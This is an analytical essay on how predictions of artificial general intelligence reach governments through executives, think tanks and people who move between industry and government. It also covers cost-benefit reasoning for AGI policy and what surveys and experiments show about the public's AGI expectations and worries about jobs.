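Officials hear much of this talk directly from the companies. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting of politicians and executives in Davos, Amodei predicted that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. Fortune (2026) reported this alongside the view of Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, that the language models behind today's leading systems would never reach humanlike intelligence. A minister who followed the meeting could have heard both views, but only Amodei's included dates that could be quoted in a speech.

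Private briefings can be more useful. In May 2026 Anthropic briefed Commission officials on the hacking abilities of a model it had shown only in preview. Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's economy commissioner, said afterwards that they had also discussed letting European companies, especially banks, take part in tests of their defences, Agence Europe reported. Anthropic had a commercial interest here too, since a model that frightens people also impresses them. But the model existed, so a bank could test whether it broke into the bank's systems, while officials had no way to test a claim about "next year".

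People carry ideas between companies and governments when they change jobs. Paul Christiano, who bet against government bonds because he expected AI to raise interest rates, led safety research at OpenAI before becoming head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Tarun Chhabra moved the other way, from the Biden White House to Anthropic's national security team. Rishi Sunak held the first international summit on AI safety as Britain's prime minister and became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft two years later. Governments need people who understand the technology, and most of those people have worked for the companies. The drawback is that an official and a lobbyist may agree about AGI because they used to work together. People took Ben Buchanan's interview with Ezra Klein seriously partly because no AI company was paying him, and too few experts have that independence.

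Think tanks supply officials with drafts and staff. Politico reported in 2023 that researchers at RAND, a large American policy institute, had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. The same foundation helped pay for fellows in congressional offices. Critics saw this as a way for wealthy donors to steer the government towards distant dangers, though the order also dealt with discrimination, privacy and fraud.

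Rivalry with China helps claims about AGI spread by all of these routes, because officials who doubt that AGI is near still have a reason to act if they suspect that Beijing believes in it. JD Vance raised this difficulty after reading *AI 2027*, when he wondered whether China would pause if America did. Companies that want public money or lighter rules can use the same argument, as can those that want restrictions on chip sales to China.

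### Planning for something that may not happen

Critics such as Shrishak say that policymakers listen to executives and ignore researchers' doubts. The speech, the commission's report and the June hearing all support the first claim. The second assumes that researchers mostly disagreed with the executives, and the evidence for that is mixed. The AAAI survey recorded doubts about current methods, not about dates, and Bengio was far from the only leading scientist who thought human-level AI might come soon. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, so policymakers who listened only to researchers would still have had reason to plan for it.

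Whether 10% is enough depends on what the plan costs and what it achieves. Let p be the chance of AGI within the period, L the harm it would do if nobody prepared, e the share of that harm a policy would prevent, and C the policy's cost. The policy is worthwhile on average if

p × e × L > C

Suppose unprepared countries face a possible $1 trillion of harm, and a $2 billion programme of inspections and emergency planning would prevent 5% of it. If the chance of that harm is 10%, the programme's expected benefit is $5 billion, which exceeds its cost. The programme breaks even at a 4% chance. Someone who thinks the chance is 3% should oppose this programme but support an equally effective one that costs half as much.

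A crash programme to build AGI gives a different result. If it costs $100 billion and prevents 20% of the harm by ensuring that a careful country builds AGI first, it breaks even only when p, the chance of AGI, reaches 50%. If it instead provokes a rival and makes the harm worse, e, the share of harm prevented, is negative and no value of p can justify the programme. In that case, a higher chance of AGI is a stronger reason to stay out of the race. Most public argument is about p, but for the most expensive policies the sign of e matters more, and a better forecast of AGI's arrival wouldn't help determine it.

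| Policy | If AGI comes within a few years | If it takes decades |
|---|---|---|
| Leave more of a budget uncommitted | Governments can respond quickly | The money can go to floods or other emergencies |
| Make AI companies hire outside auditors | Officials may learn of dangerous models in time | Audits still catch ordinary failures |
| Build very large public data centres | More countries can train and test the best models | Expensive chips go out of date |
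| Run a crash programme to build AGI | The country may win, with less time for safety | Much of the money goes to waste, and a rival may have started its own |

The first two policies make sense under a wide range of forecasts. Von der Leyen's call for flexibility belongs in the first row, so she could have dropped her prediction without weakening her case. The policies in the lower rows need much better evidence, but the commission that recommended one of them offered the least evidence.

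Critics are right to fear that if L is human extinction, someone can set it so high that even a one-in-a-billion chance seems to justify any expense. The same arithmetic could be applied to an asteroid or an alien invasion. A government can guard against this by requiring evidence for p before multiplying it by L, and by comparing AGI with other dangers competing for the same money. The evidence for a real chance of AGI within a few years was respectable in 2025 and is much stronger now, so AGI passes this test more easily than an alien invasion does.

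Preparing for AGI also has drawbacks besides the money it takes. Shrishak, whom Walsh quotes, points to people whom AI already harms through discrimination and loss of privacy, and a regulator that spends its time on AGI has less left for them. An auditor can check a model for both present harms and AGI risks, but the two aims conflict when a government weakens current rules to win a race to AGI, as Bieker and Nolan see happening in Europe. An official who wrongly announces human-level AI for next year will also find it harder to get funding when a later warning is justified.

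Governments can plan for AGI without predicting when it will arrive by agreeing in advance what they will do once AI reaches a measured level of ability. Legislators could, for example, require outside inspections when AI does a certain share of a company's research, whether that happens in 2027 or 2040. People who disagree about the date can support the same rule, since those who expect AGI late also expect the rule to impose no burden for years. But the rule only works if someone outside the companies can take the measurement. Anthropic kept much of METR's best evidence from the public, so a government relying on such a rule would need the legal power to see that kind of evidence.

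## What the public expects, and whether the talk has changed it

Ordinary people hear about AGI from many of the same executives and newspapers as officials do. Survey results vary widely on when the public expects it. In 2023 the median American thought AGI was two years away, while in 2024 most Swedes thought AI would never do every job as well as people. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions asked.

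### Asking when without saying what

The American figure comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which Sentience Institute, a US research group, has run since 2021. The institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* gives median predictions of two years until AGI, five until "human-level" AI and five until superintelligence. The survey didn't define any of these terms.

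Many researchers use "AGI" and "human-level AI" to mean roughly the same thing, so the three-year gap suggests that respondents took "general" to mean something weaker. If they were thinking of a chatbot that can discuss any subject, their two-year forecast was cautious, because ChatGPT could already do that. The median forecast was the same for human-level AI and superintelligence, either because respondents expected one to follow the other almost immediately or because they saw no difference between them.

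The Swedish question was more concrete. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could do "all types of jobs as well as humans". They invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to take part between June and October 2024, and 1,026 did. Anyone who said yes to the question then chose a period, from less than a year to more than 20 years. About 72% said it would never happen, and 13% expected it within ten years.

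Asking about jobs probably made people more sceptical, as Fors Connolly and colleagues acknowledge. AI researchers had also given a far later date for automating every occupation than for automating every task. Because the question was yes-or-no, someone who saw a 40% chance of such machines had to answer "will not", just like someone who thought they were impossible. The 72% therefore includes an unknown number of people who take the possibility seriously.

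In the same survey, 34% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, but only 28% expected AI to do all jobs as well as people. At least one respondent in 20 must therefore have expected the first but not the second. The two views may be compatible, since a machine might surpass people at military strategy and still be worse at childcare. But some of the public evidently don't share forecasters' usual assumption that AGI comes before superintelligence.

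Pollsters can avoid having to define artificial general intelligence by asking about particular skills. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 US adults between March 31 and April 2 and asked each to compare AI with professionals at 15 of 22 abilities, now and in ten years.

| Ability | AI is better now | AI will be better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
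| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |

Most Americans did not expect AI to beat professionals at any of the 22 abilities by 2036. AGI only has to match people, but just 33% expected AI to run a business at least as well as a professional. People also gave very similar answers about AI now and AI in ten years. Either they expected AI to improve very little in a decade, or many gave little thought to the question about the future. Neither explanation fits a public that expects AGI within a few years.

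### The public and the experts

In 2018 the public expected high-level machine intelligence much sooner than experts did. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports a survey in which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. The median respondent gave a 54% chance by 2028. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers using the same method as a 2016 survey of AI researchers, the public's forecast reached a 50% chance in 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers.

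The researchers had forecast something harder, machines that beat all people at every task. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained a 35-year gap, partly because an earlier pilot had produced similar results. They describe the pilot as using the researchers' definition, but the wording they quote refers to "the intelligence of an average human being", which is also an easier standard. Some respondents may also have said 50% because they had no idea, and because the earliest year in the question was 2028, such a guess would look like a short timeline.

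Later studies found the two groups much closer, or found the public later.

| Forecast | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of human-level machines (public asked in 2018, experts in 2016) | 2026 | 2061 |
| AI able to do every job (public in Sweden, 2024; researchers, 2023) | Never | 2116 |
| 50% chance of AI with subjective experience (both 2024) | 2050 | 2050 |
| AI able to do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success (both 2026) | 2037 | 2030 |

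Only the last two rows compare answers to the same question in the same study. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) is about whether AI will feel anything, which is separate from what it can do. The public and the researchers had the same median forecast, but the public's answers varied much more, with a standard deviation of 463 years against the researchers' 207. In 2023 the AIMS survey found a median forecast of five years for "sentient" AI, a very similar idea. The median forecasts from these two surveys of Americans, taken about a year apart, therefore differed by more than 20 years.

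The software forecasts come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which includes members of the public as well as experts and superforecasters. When the spring 2026 survey opened, the best AI could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. The public's median forecast for the end of the year was three hours, close to the experts' 3.4. Reaching three hours by then would take one doubling in about eight months. At that pace, AI would be able to complete eight-hour tasks around the end of 2027, but the public's median forecast for that milestone was 2037.

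The experts' date of 2030 also assumed a slowdown, but the public's gap is much larger. One possible reason is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) list this bias among the reasons that warnings about AI fail to engage people.

The public has therefore predicted later dates than experts at least once, on a narrow question about software. It is unclear whether the public also expects AGI later than experts do, because the institute's summary gives AGI dates only for experts and superforecasters.

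### What changed between surveys

In the AIMS surveys, people's timelines became shorter between 2021 and 2023. ChatGPT came out in between, so the chatbot or the publicity around it may have caused the change, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

The following years are harder to interpret. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, despite plenty of talk about AGI and much better models, the public's average on LEAP's ten-point scale of how much AI will change society by 2040 rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. Experts' and superforecasters' averages rose more. In March 2026, though, a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also found that opinions of AI had worsened even though more people were using it.

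A shift between two surveys, even a large one, could not show whether talk had caused it. Suppose 40% of people who use AI expect AGI within ten years, compared with 15% of those who don't. If the share of users rises from 20% to 60%, the overall share expecting AGI rises from 20% to 30%, even if no article or speech changed anyone's mind. The same rise could happen if nobody new tried AI and the news persuaded one person in ten. A pollster who recorded only the totals could not tell these cases apart.

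YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (July 2026) found that heavy users of AI were more likely than others to think it was better than people at complex reasoning. Using AI may have led them to this view, but people who already think highly of AI are also more likely to use it. In either case, talk of artificial general intelligence could come first, since someone may try a chatbot after reading that AI will soon match human intelligence.

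All these polls predate September 2026, when Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, so they cannot show whether anyone believed that claim.

### Experiments with headlines

An experiment can isolate the effect of talk by randomly assigning people to read different things. The groups should then be alike in how much they use AI, so any large difference in their answers probably comes from what they read.

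For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' texts would differ only in content.

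Reading a few headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The average would rise by 0.28 if 28 in every 100 people raised their rating by one point and the rest didn't change theirs.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether such stories distract people from harms that AI already causes, as Belsunces Gonçalves and other critics argue. They found no consistent sign of this. In the second experiment, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The correction was needed because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if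 all 69 effects were zero, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by chance.

This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people forget about biased algorithms. It doesn't settle whether such warnings crowd out other concerns in parliaments and newspapers, where time and space are limited in a way that one person's worries may not be. Participants rated how likely outcomes were within ten years but did not predict when AGI would arrive, so the study can't show whether alarming headlines make readers expect it sooner.

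### Experiments with dates

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how forecast dates affect people's views of AI and jobs. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group read no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how worried they were and which policies they supported.

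The dates made little difference. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that people who read about AI's rapid progress predicted automation slightly sooner, but their support for retraining or a universal basic income barely changed. Only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about losing a job. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable than the earlier dates. If they are right, an executive who says AGI is two years away may alarm the public less than one who says it will take decades. The 2060 result could also be chance, because it was one of several comparisons, so it needs repeating.

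The university's headline goes further than the experiment, which tested whether a date makes people more worried, not whether they worry at all. In YouGov's spring poll, 36% of workers said they were very or somewhat concerned that they would lose their job, hours or pay because of AI.

With about 610 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect a shift of roughly a sixth of a standard deviation, but it could easily have missed smaller ones. A more serious limitation is that the control group had already lived through 16 months of news about ChatGPT. If that coverage had moved everyone's expected dates, one more article would add little. The experiment therefore measured the effect of one more forecast rather than years of them, and few people who have heard nothing about AI remain to serve as a comparison.

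AI was also much weaker in early 2024. A reader who doubted then that AI could replace software engineers by 2026 might find a similar forecast easier to believe now.

### From belief to behaviour

Americans want more regulation of AI even though few seem to expect AGI soon. In YouGov's spring poll, 75% wanted AI to be more regulated and 64% thought it would reduce the number of jobs. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that half of Americans thought such systems very likely to cause significant harm if companies built them "without proper safeguards". That condition makes agreement easier, because few people would expect good results from a dangerous technology without safeguards.

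Together with Menon and Zhang's results, these polls suggest that public support for regulation depends more on what people think AI will do than on when they expect AGI. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found something similar among experts. The experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they expected different effects from very capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would come. They strongly favoured targeted help such as retraining. The public supported that too, but wanted broader measures as well, including a job guarantee and a universal basic income.

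Respondents can support a policy without giving anything up, but changing careers can cost them years of income. People also have little reason to retrain if they believe AI will mostly replace others. In YouGov's poll, 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% said the same of their own lives. Among workers, 41% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found the same pattern a year earlier, when Americans expected job losses but workers did not think their own jobs would disappear.

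The evidence that talk of AGI has changed what people do is mostly anecdotal. Eli Lifland mentioned people who took up AI safety work because of *AI 2027*, and Paul Christiano bet against government bonds, but both belong to a small community that follows AI forecasts closely. The low US saving rate is weak evidence, since rising share prices could explain it. A poll in which 75% want more regulation doesn't show that any of them would vote against their usual party to get it.

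Hoes and Gilardi came closest to measuring behaviour, because they gave some participants a chance to sign a petition for responsible AI development. Their article concentrates on beliefs and doesn't report whether the headlines produced more signatures. Signing a petition takes only a few seconds, so even a clear result wouldn't have shown whether people change their careers or savings. To detect that, researchers would have to send forecasts to a random half of a group and question everyone in it for years about when they expect AGI, how they use AI, their jobs and their money.
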